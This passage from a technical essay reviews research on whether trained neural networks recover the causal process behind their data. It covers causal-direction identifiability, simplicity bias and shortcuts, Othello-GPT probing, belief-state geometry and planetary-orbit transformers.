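In some cases even the 64 bits disappear. Let $X$ be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $Y = X + N$, where $N$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Then $Y$ has variance 2. One can generate exactly the same data by drawing $Y$ first and setting $X = Y/2 + M$, where $M$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance ½. The probability density of a pair $(x, y)$ depends on the left side of the following equation in the first model and on the right side in the second:

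$$x^2 + (y-x)^2 = \frac{y^2}{2} + 2\left(x - \frac{y}{2}\right)^2$$

The two sides are equal for every $x$ and $y$, so each pair costs the same number of bits under either model, and no amount of data can separate them. They disagree only about interventions:

| Situation | If $X$ causes $Y$ | If $Y$ causes $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observes $X = 2$ | $Y$ averages 2 | $Y$ averages 2 |
| Someone sets $X$ to 2 | $Y$ averages 2 | $Y$ averages 0 |
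| Someone observes $Y = 2$ | $X$ averages 1 | $X$ averages 1 |
| Someone sets $Y$ to 2 | $X$ averages 0 | $X$ averages 1 |

A hidden variable that causes both $X$ and $Y$ could also produce the same data, and then setting either one would not change the other.

The first model's three numbers (1, 1 and 1) might look simpler than the second's (2, ½ and ½), but only because of the choice of units. Dividing $Y$ by $\sqrt{2}$ gives both variables variance 1, and each model then multiplies its cause by about 0.71 and adds noise with variance ½. The two descriptions are now identical except that the variables swap roles, so they have the same length.

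Only further assumptions or further data can break the tie:

- **Noise that isn't Gaussian.** Suppose $X$ and $N$ are each $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. The variances are the same as before, and the best straight-line prediction of $X$ is still $Y/2$. But when $Y$ is 2 or $-2$ this prediction is exactly right, and when $Y$ is 0 it is always wrong by 1. The error now depends on $Y$, so the reverse model can't use independent noise. Someone who assumes a linear mechanism with independent noise can rule it out.
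- **A curved mechanism.** If $Y$ is a nonlinear function of $X$ plus independent noise, the reverse direction usually can't have the same form. The assumption that noise is added independently does the work here too.
- **Known noise levels.** If the cause and the noise must have equal variance in the original units, only the first model qualifies.
- **Data from changed conditions.** Suppose the variance of $X$ rises to 4 in a second setting while the mechanism stays the same. The first model has to change one number. The second has to change all three, to a variance of 5 for $Y$, a multiplier of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.8. With ten such settings, the causal model needs 12 numbers and the reverse model needs 30, if one describes each part separately.

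The last option is the most promising for large networks because it relies on varied data instead of an assumption about the shape of the noise. It still assumes that the changes affected $X$ but not the mechanism.

Tamim (2026), in *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*, claims that the true causal factorisation is always shorter to describe than a non-causal one. The Gaussian case is a counterexample. Tamim later concedes that no method can identify the causal direction in that case, and also argues that compression alone can't distinguish correlation from causation. A defensible version of the claim is that the causal description is often shorter if the mechanisms are independent and described separately, and the distribution has no special symmetry.

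His own method trains one network to predict $Y$ from $X$ and another to predict $X$ from $Y$, and treats the direction learned faster as causal. He reports 26 correct answers out of 30 on synthetic data. In the linear Gaussian case it got none of 30 right, a result he calls indistinguishable from random. But random guessing would get about 15 right, and none right only about once in a billion sets of 30, so either the method is biased there or he counted ties as errors.

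His proof also assumes that the reverse direction leaves more unavoidable error, but the two bell curves are a counterexample. If the curves are centred on $-1$ and $1$ with a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise makes up 20% of the variance of $Y$, so no network can predict $Y$ from $X$ with less error than that. Predicting $X$ from $Y$ leaves only about 7%, because the curves barely overlap. Only the network running against the causal direction could therefore reach an error target of 10%. His theorem excludes the example's two-valued cause and linear mechanism, but spreading the two values slightly and bending the line a little would meet the theorem's conditions without changing the figures much.

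### Shortcuts and the amount of data

So far both descriptions have fitted the data equally well. In practice, a learner often has to choose between a simple model that predicts fairly well and a more complicated one that predicts better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that networks make this choice as a two-part code would. For $N$ labelled examples, the preferred model $p$ has the lowest value of

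$$L(p) + N\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x)\right]$$

The first term is the length of the model, and the expectation is the average number of extra bits per label used by coding with $p_x$ instead of the true probabilities $p^*_x$. As with the free energy, more data can therefore make a more complex model preferable.

Take the task of telling water birds from land birds in photographs. A spurious model looks at the background, a robust model looks at the bird, and a Bayes-optimal model combines every available clue, including signs of where the photograph came from. Suppose describing these models takes 50, 250 and 1,250 bits, and their extra costs are 0.4, 0.1 and 0 bits per label. The totals in bits are:

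| Examples | Spurious | Robust | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 260 | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 450 | 350 | 1,250 |
| 5,000 | 2,050 | 750 | 1,250 |
| 20,000 | 8,050 | 2,250 | 1,250 |

The robust model gives a shorter description than the spurious one above about 667 examples, where $50 + 0.4N = 250 + 0.1N$. The Bayes-optimal model gives a shorter description than the robust one above 10,000, where $250 + 0.1N = 1{,}250$. The shortest description relies on the bird alone only between these sizes. With less data the learner uses a shortcut, and with more it uses location clues that may mislead it in new places.

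Marty and colleagues built a test in which they could control each of these costs. A network sees a 32-by-32-pixel image of a handwritten digit and has to decide whether the digit is 5 or more. Each image belongs to one of two environments and contains three kinds of clue:

1. The shape of the digit determines the label, except that the experimenters flip a chosen share of labels at random.
2. The digit's colour depends on both the label and the environment. Red means a high digit in one environment and a low digit in the other.
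3. A pattern of 32 black or white pixels down the right edge serves as a watermark. Each environment has its own set of patterns, so a network that memorises them can identify the environment and then read the label from the colour.

They ran two main experiments. In the first, 75% of images came from one environment, and there were no flipped labels or watermarks. Colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while shape could always give it. In the second, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. They flipped 15% of labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy, and used 50 watermarks per environment. A model that learned all 100 patterns could reach perfect accuracy.

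Marty and colleagues made a prequential estimate of how many bits it takes to describe each model. They trained networks on data in which only one kind of clue was informative, and added up the extra bits the networks needed before they had learned to use it. They also included partly trained networks as candidates, since a learner might pick up only the rough shape of a digit. They added the bits needed to encode the original data's labels to each candidate's description length, then found the number of examples at which the shortest total switched from one clue to another.

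Separately, they trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 256 units on the full images, using different amounts of data. To see which clue a network relied on, they shuffled one clue at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

The networks switched at about the predicted dataset sizes. In the first experiment, they moved from colour to shape as the data grew. In the second, they relied most on shape at intermediate sizes, then switched to the watermarks and colour. When Marty and colleagues made the colour clue noisier, the networks switched to shape with less data. When they made shape less reliable, the networks switched away from it with less data. The theory also predicts that a larger set of watermarks should delay that second switch. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 and lay close to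 the line of equality.

This is good evidence that code length can predict which clues a network will use, but the prediction is partly circular. A clue counts as simple if the same kind of network learns it from few examples, so the theory predicts how a network learns from all the clues together using how quickly it learns each one alone. The real networks also switched gradually between clues because they could use a bit of both, whereas the theory considers only models that use separate clues. Estimating the code lengths meant training many networks from scratch, so Marty and colleagues kept the networks and images small. The results may not carry over to large models or to clues that overlap.

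The theory also explains an earlier result about shortcuts. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined an image of a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, so that either half predicted the label. The trained networks relied almost entirely on the digit. When the experimenters randomised the digits, accuracy fell to about chance, although the photographs still predicted the label. A model based on either half needs no extra bits to encode each label, so the model with the shorter description keeps its advantage however much data one adds. Only examples in which the two halves disagree would favour a model that uses the photographs.

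These networks compress only labels, so they are a weak test of the causal premise. In the coloured-digit test, the label helps to determine the colour, so the networks with the most data were predicting a cause from its effect. A model that generated the whole image would need to represent the rule for colours, though the Gaussian case shows that even a perfect model of all the data may not determine the direction of causation.

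### Variables that nobody observed

In that test the experimenters knew which variables they had used. A network trained on raw pixels would have to find the variables for itself, which is harder than finding the direction between two known ones. Suppose two independent Gaussian variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with variance 1, control the size and brightness of an object in a picture. Now define

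$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The variables $u$ and $v$ are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. A program could draw $u$ and $v$, convert them into size and brightness, and produce exactly the same distribution of pictures. But changing $u$ alters both size and brightness, so a network that had learned $u$ and $v$ would model the pictures perfectly without representing either of the original variables.

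Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved more generally that any set of independent latent variables can be mixed completely in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to separate the original variables without some form of supervision. The theorem does not rule out a learner whose architecture or simplicity bias happens to favour the right variables, but that bias has to suit the data. In the example, converting from $u$ and $v$ requires extra code only if the program that draws the picture takes size and brightness as inputs.

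Later positive results use additional information to break the symmetry. If $z_1$ has variance 4 in a second set of pictures and $z_2$ still has variance 1, then $u$ and $v$ have a covariance of 1.5. They are no longer independent, so we can reject them if we assume that the true variables are independent in both sets. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) proves that latent variables can be recovered, up to simple transformations, if their distributions vary enough with something observed, such as the time or a class label. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2023) allows the latent variables to cause one another. It shows that, for linear models, one intervention on each latent variable is enough to identify the model, and that leaving out even one can make different models impossible to tell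 apart.

Interventions can also give a learner a reason to have a causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent whose decisions stay close to optimal under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. The closer to optimal its decisions are, the more accurate the model must be. In the Gaussian case, suppose an agent has to bet on $Y$ after learning that someone has set $X$ to 2. It should bet on 2 if $X$ causes $Y$ and on 0 if not, so its bets reveal which model it is using. The proof recovers a whole causal model in a similar way, by finding the points where the agent's best decision changes.

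The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the relevant variables are given in advance, the agent knows which intervention has taken place, and its decisions don't affect the variables it is reasoning about. It also assumes that the agent already adapts well, so it can't show that training on a fixed data set will produce such an agent. A classifier that never faces an intervention can score perfectly with either Gaussian model. Language models may be better placed to learn causal structure, because text includes many accounts of experiments, repairs and accidents, though reading about an intervention isn't the same as having to act under one.

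### When the learner can't run the generator

Solomonoff's predictor and Kolmogorov complexity both ignore how long a program takes to run. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask what changes when the learner's computing time is limited. Among all programs that assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, they pick the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

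The length of the chosen program, $|P|$, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures how much structure a learner with a given amount of computing time can extract. The second part of the description, called time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that learner.

The output of a secure pseudorandom generator, like the digits of π, comes from a short program but looks random. If such generators exist, as cryptographers assume, no fast program can distinguish their output from coin flips. For a learner with limited time, the output therefore has almost no structure and nearly maximum entropy.

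Conversely, a learner may need structure that the generator's own code lacks. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from Sutskever, in which a model has to predict the murderer's name near the end of a mystery novel. The author could choose the murderer first and then invent the clues. The model has to work backwards from the clues to the murderer, a skill the author never needed.

They reproduced this in a small experiment with sequences built from eight symbols. The generator only had to look up the probability of each symbol following another in a table. The network was given the table with some entries hidden, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. To predict well, it had to use the visible entries and estimate the hidden ones from the sequence. Its final loss matched the theoretical loss for a method that does both. The measured epiplexity was higher when part of the table was hidden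 than when all or none of it was, as expected if the network had to learn two methods instead of one.

Limited computation can also make a longer description more useful than the true rule. In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have only eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify the whole rule. Yet some rules, such as rule 54, produce patterns that travel along the row and collide. A learner without enough time to apply the rule over and over can do better by recognising these patterns and learning what happens when they collide, even though the rule contains no term for them.

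Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the state of rule 54 many steps ahead. Networks that predicted the final state directly found more structure as their computing budget grew. Networks that worked through the intermediate states did worse on small budgets but better past a certain budget, where both their total description length and their epiplexity fell abruptly. Based on the code lengths, Finzi and colleagues think these networks had switched to simulating the short rule. They expect such drops to be rare with natural data, where more computing power should usually reveal more structure.

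The bouncing ball is itself a pattern of this kind. A complete physical account of the scene would describe atoms and have no separate term for a ball. Nobody could run that account as a simulation, but a simulator that tracks one height and one velocity predicts the frames almost perfectly. A learner with limited computation may therefore have a better reason to represent balls than Solomonoff's predictor does. But that reason depends on the learner's limited computation rather than on description length. The learner would be modelling the source at a level it has enough computation to model, and a learner with more or less computation might find a different level more useful.

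Limited computing time also breaks the symmetry between predicting $Y$ from $X$ and predicting $X$ from $Y$. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no known fast method recovers them from their product on an ordinary computer. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if suitable one-way functions exist, a time-limited learner needs a longer description for the same data in one order than in the other. This might seem to restore the causal direction that the shortest description lacked, since many natural processes are easier to run forwards than backwards.

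But the easier order needn't be the causal one. Suppose a codebreaker receives an encrypted number and finds the original by trying every possibility. The encrypted number caused the codebreaker's answer, but a fast program for generating both numbers would have to produce the answer first and then encrypt it. A network can also learn more from the harder order. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final position or as the position followed by the moves. Moves cause positions, so the second order reverses the causal one. It was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, and after fine-tuning, the networks trained on it were better at judging which side was ahead.

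## Whether trained networks recover the process behind their data

Since theory doesn't guarantee that a good predictor models the causes of its data, researchers have tested networks on data whose source they control, such as board games, simulated planets and small random processes. "Recovering the process" can mean passing any of three tests, each harder than the one before:

1. *Reading.* Someone can work out the hidden state of the process from the network's activations.
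2. *Editing.* Changing the activations to encode a different state changes the output as the real process would.
3. *Transfer.* The network relies on that state when it learns a new task from a few examples.

A network that predicts the video of the bouncing ball passes the reading test if someone can calculate the ball's velocity from its activations. It passes the editing test if reversing the encoded velocity makes it predict a ball moving the other way. It passes the transfer test if, after training on a few examples of the ball's kinetic energy, it gives the right energy at speeds not in those examples.

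A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity, such as a ball's velocity, from a network's activations. Its success is weak evidence that the network computes the quantity, because the input usually determines it. Two video frames determine the ball's velocity, for example, so a powerful enough probe could calculate it from activations that merely copy the frames. Researchers reduce this risk by using simple probes and by comparing the results with those from an untrained network. Even so, a probe may find information that the network does not use to produce its output.

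### The board in Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) studied a network that predicts moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole board, which depends on all the earlier moves.

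Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that Li and colleagues trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was written as a list of squares, and the network wasn't given the rules or the layout of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. They then chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

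A probe with one hidden layer misread only 1.7% of squares from the trained network's activations, compared with about 26% from an untrained network's. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of activations, always misread more than 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes did poorly because they were trained to classify squares as black, white or empty, while the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 62% for always guessing the most common content of each square at that point in the game.

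Either description can be converted into the other if one knows whose turn it is. If $m$ is $1$ for a disc of the player to move and $-1$ for an opponent's disc, and $t$ is $1$ on black's turns and $-1$ on white's, then the disc is black when $mt = 1$. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ gives their product, so a linear probe for colour fails even though the network represents the board. As with multiplication modulo a prime, people recognised the network's variables only after they looked for the right ones.

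Othello-GPT also passes the editing test. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe decoded a board with one disc flipped, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, counting both missing and illegal moves, against 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single direction, such as "mine", to the activations in each layer. The average was 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc this way and 0.02 when they erased one.

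However, the network's representation of the board only partly explains its moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the right moves could increasingly often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules are enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the board representation still changed the network's moves in the endgame, so it seems to use several methods at once.

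The choice of training games also affects the results. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games. It predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe misread 9.4% of the board squares. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board from their activations with up to 99% accuracy. This shows that the board can be recovered from larger models too, but not that those models use it.

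### Beliefs about a hidden state

A list of Othello moves determines the board, but most data leave the hidden state of their source uncertain. The best possible predictor then tracks the probability of each state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether transformers represent these probabilities.

Their main process has three hidden states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then outputs a letter. State 1 gives A with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075, and states 2 and 3 favour B and C in the same way. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters starts with a belief of one third in each state and updates it after each letter $x$:

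$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the row of three probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of moving from each state to each other state while producing $x$. Because $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the letters are A and then B. After A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The possible change of state turns this into (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). Multiplying by each state's chance of producing B gives (0.058, 0.097, 0.009), and dividing by the total gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Other sequences work the same way:

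| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief is a point in a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about a different state. Seeing an A moves every point towards the first corner, while B and C move it towards the second and third. Among long sequences, those ending in A produce beliefs that form a shrunken, distorted copy of the whole set, as do those ending in B or C. Each copy contains three smaller copies, one for each possible second-to-last letter, and so on. The beliefs therefore form a fractal, although the process has only three states.

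Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on these letters and looked for a linear map from the 64 activations in its last layer to the three probabilities. The mapped activations closely resembled the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and persisted when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the pattern collapsed to a blob in the centre.

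This result is less surprising than the picture suggests, because the correct probabilities for the next letter determine the belief. In the three-state process, the probability that the next letter is A equals $0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_1$, where $\eta_1$ is the belief in state 1, and the same holds for B and C. A network trained to output these probabilities must therefore contain the information needed to work out the belief, whether or not it represents hidden states in any deeper sense.

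A process with five hidden states provides a better test. It outputs two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts a new group of three. Suppose an observer knows where each group starts. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but it does affect the third. If the second bit is 1, for example, the third will be the opposite of the first. A transformer can retrieve the first bit when it predicts the third, so it wouldn't have to represent this difference in advance.

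Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs about the process's hidden state ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched differences in next-symbol predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). No single layer contained this pattern, so they had to combine activations from all layers. The process has only 36 distinct beliefs, and a linear map from at least 256 activations has considerable freedom in placing 36 points.

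They did not try the editing test, and they say they have not shown that the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Infinitely many hidden processes produce the same sequences, so reading the network's activations can't identify a unique source. At most, a network could recover the smallest of these processes from the sequences. A network trained on realistic data would also have to compress its beliefs, because the possible states of a board game, for example, far outnumber the network's activations.

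### Tracking the parts separately

Tracking each part of the world separately is one way to compress beliefs. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes side by side, three with three symbols and two with four. They gave each of the 432 combinations of symbols its own token, so the tokens themselves did not show that they had parts. A joint belief about all five processes needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. Five separate beliefs need only two dimensions each, or 10 in total, and lose no information if the processes are independent.

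After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations. The main network had only 120 dimensions, fewer than the 135 needed to capture the joint belief by the same 95% standard, so it could hardly have represented the joint belief in full. Networks with 480 dimensions provide stronger evidence, because they had enough room for the joint belief and also tracked the parts separately. The directions used for different processes became nearly perpendicular during training.

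Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking them separately loses information. The networks still dropped to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later used more dimensions and predicted better. This resembles the staged learning of saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

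The transformer's output layer could partly explain this preference. When the processes are independent, the log probability of a token is the sum of the log probabilities of its parts, and an output layer also adds scores. In these processes, as in the original three-state one, the belief about each part also corresponds exactly to the odds for its next symbol. The experiment shows that training can find hidden parts, but not whether the network models those parts or has only found a convenient way to compute the next token.

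### A street map that doesn't hold together

Most of the unfavourable results come from tests of network behaviour. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) examined networks trained on taxi routes, written as sequences of turns. A network that has learned the street map should treat two routes to the same intersection alike, because the same turns can follow either one.

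Checking only the next turn can miss mistakes, because two intersections may both allow a left turn and differ only in what is possible three turns later. The paper therefore also compares longer sequences of turns. On whether it treated routes to the same intersection alike, a network trained on random walks through the streets scored 100% when the test covered single turns, but 50% on the full test. Networks did worse at intersections with more two-way streets.

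The network's implied map is therefore inconsistent, even though its next turns look right. Because the test uses only outputs, it can't show whether the activations contain an accurate map that the network doesn't use reliably. The test is also sensitive to low error rates. A network that made a mistake at 1% of turns would make at least one in about 40% of 50-turn continuations.

The paper applied the same kind of test to Othello. The network trained on random games passed, but the one trained on championship games failed. This agrees with the probing results, in which the board was much harder to read from the championship network.

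### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a transfer test to check whether pretraining had given a network a model of the process behind its data. They fine-tuned the network on many small data sets in which the answer depends only on the process's true hidden state, then examined its answers for other inputs. If it had learned such a model, those answers should depend on the state too.

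Their main example was planetary motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as training examples. Its force predictions were poor.

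They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force across 10,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When a model had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

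Part of this test may be unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star. Jupiter moves the Sun by about 0.5% of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the network received positions rounded to about 1.4% of that distance. The orbits therefore contain almost no information about the planets' masses, which the network needed. This can't explain the whole failure, because a network that had learned Newton's law could still have got the force's dependence on distance right.

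Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way Vafa and colleagues encoded the network's data, dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins and giving each bin its own token. The network had to learn from examples that bins 3,500 and 3,501, for instance, are neighbours. Liu and colleagues could recover positions from the trained network's token vectors only roughly, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly compute distances or forces.

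They therefore trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, with a little noise added to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. The result depended on how many past positions the network received:

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $R^2 \approx 0.999$ | $R^2 \approx 0.9$ |
| 100 | $R^2 \approx 0.9$ | $R^2 \approx 0.998$ |

With 100 positions, the network apparently fits an ellipse and continues it, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. With two positions, it can't fit an ellipse directly. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $\mathbf{a}$ is its acceleration, then for short time steps

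$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}\,\Delta t^2$$

This is the rule for the bouncing ball again, with the Sun's pull in place of constant gravity.

The equation also shows why reading the force from a network is weak evidence. Rearranging it gives the acceleration from the two inputs and the correct output, using only addition and subtraction. A linear probe might therefore find the horizontal and vertical parts of the force in any network that predicts well from two positions. Liu and colleagues could also read the force's overall strength, which is better evidence because it is not a weighted sum of those positions. But they used only probes, so nobody knows whether these networks would pass the editing or transfer tests.

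More important for the causal premise, the networks with longer contexts predicted more accurately. An estimate based on 100 positions is less sensitive to noise than one based on two. The training data contained only undisturbed orbits, which a network can predict by fitting an ellipse. Newton's law becomes necessary when something disturbs the planet, such as a passing star, and, as with the ball and its shadow, the data never included that situation.

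### Correct answers from disordered parts

A network can also give the right output by combining many partial solutions. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that training by gradient descent usually produces such networks. They call a representation fractured if the network splits up information that belongs together, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another.

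Two networks could draw the same symmetrical face using different internal values. In one, a single value sets the width of both eyes. In the other, each eye has its own value, and the left eye's value also shifts the mouth slightly. Their finished drawings would look the same, but changing the left eye's value in the second network would produce a lopsided face with a crooked mouth. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this gap in causal terms, as representations that match on observed data but differ under intervention.

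Kumar and colleagues describe a tendency towards disordered representations, so a few orderly networks don't refute it. The transformers that tracked five processes in nearly perpendicular directions are a counterexample, but the experimenters had built their training data from cleanly separate parts. Disorder is also hard to establish by examining a network's internals. Othello-GPT's representation of the board looked nonlinear when researchers probed for black and white pieces, but Nanda and colleagues found a linear one by probing for the current player's pieces and the opponent's.

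*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple properties of a sum, such as the range its result falls in, and raise the scores of matching answers. For example, the paper classifies one late-layer neuron as responding to results from 4 to 6, and the tokens whose scores that neuron raises most include 5, 005 and 05.

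Together, rules like these can give exactly the right answer. If one set of neurons favours numbers from 290 to 299 and another favours numbers ending in 4, only 294 gets support from both. Adding digit by digit and carrying works for numbers of any length, but a collection of ranges may not cover numbers larger than those in the training text. The small networks trained on modular addition learned a single algorithm instead, but they trained only on that task and used weight decay. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

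### Why Othello-GPT can pass two tests while similar networks fail the third

The favourable results come mostly from reading, and the clearest failures come from transfer, so part of the disagreement is about the tests. Othello is the only case here that researchers have studied with all three tests, although they used different networks.

Vafa and colleagues pretrained several kinds of network on Othello and on a simpler problem, in which a marker moves left or right along a line of five positions. They then gave every board or position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned each network on a few examples, and tested it on the rest. Two scores measure whether inputs that lead to the same state get the same answer and whether different states get different answers. Both run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one.

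| Network | Task | Same state, same answer | Different states, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | Othello | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, pretrained | Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | Line | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Transformer, pretrained | Line | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| LSTM, not pretrained | Line | 0.456 | 0.718 |
| LSTM, pretrained | Line | 0.782 | 0.921 |

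An LSTM is an older kind of network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a summary forward. On Othello, pretraining didn't help the transformer treat matching boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues found that the pretrained networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The network had apparently kept the part of the board state that its original task required.

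This doesn't contradict the editing results. Othello-GPT's activations contain the board along with other information, such as which squares the players used and which discs the last move flipped. Fine-tuning on a few examples can pick up any of it. A poor transfer score therefore means that the network doesn't rely on the board by default when it learns something new, though the board may still be present and play a part in predicting moves.

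### Conditions that might favour recovery

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, give a theory of when a preference for simple functions leads a network to recover the true hidden variables behind its data. They treat every variable as $1$ or $-1$ and write each function as a sum of products of its inputs. A function's degree is the largest number of inputs in any of these products. For example, copying one input has degree 1, and multiplying three inputs has degree 3.

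A network can solve each task directly from the data, or it can first compute a shared representation and solve every task from that. The complexity of the second approach is the degree of the representation plus the degrees of the remaining steps. Zhang, Chen and Chen prove that, for a single task, the direct solution is never more complex. Simplicity therefore does not favour representing the hidden variables when a network is trained on one task.

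A shared representation can make the overall solution simpler when there are many tasks. With $d$ hidden variables, it does so whenever it lowers the tasks' combined degree by more than $d^2$. Suppose there are three hidden variables, and each task has degree 3 when solved directly but degree 1 when solved from the representation. The representation then lowers the combined degree by 2 per task, or 10 across five tasks, which exceeds the threshold of 9.

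The data alone don't determine the representation, because others can hold the same information as the true hidden variables. For example, size and brightness can be replaced by their sum and difference. If every function of the hidden variables is equally likely to be a task, all such representations lead to equally complex solutions on average. But if simple functions are even slightly more common, the representation that gives the simplest solutions on average consists of the true hidden variables, apart from their order and sign.

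This may explain why Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "theirs" rather than black or white. A rule for legal moves can refer to "my discs" without mentioning whose turn it is. With black and white, the rule would have to multiply each disc's colour by the turn, which raises its degree. The bias towards simplicity seems to have selected the variables that make prediction simple, rather than the ones people tried first.

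The theorem assumes an unlimited number of tasks, a small chance that a task's target is itself a hidden variable, and a network that reaches the lowest total degree. It doesn't model gradient descent or causal relations among the hidden variables. The network's architecture must also suit the tasks, or the representation with the lowest total degree may scramble the variables.

Task variety may explain some of the results. Predicting Othello moves means judging 60 squares at once, and random games include a huge range of boards. The orbit network always had the same task, and an ellipse was enough for it. Championship games are less varied than random ones, but Li and colleagues also had nearly 180 times fewer of them for training, so either difference could explain the network's weaker representation of the board. The taxi network's result is harder to explain this way, because random walks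 should provide plenty of variety.

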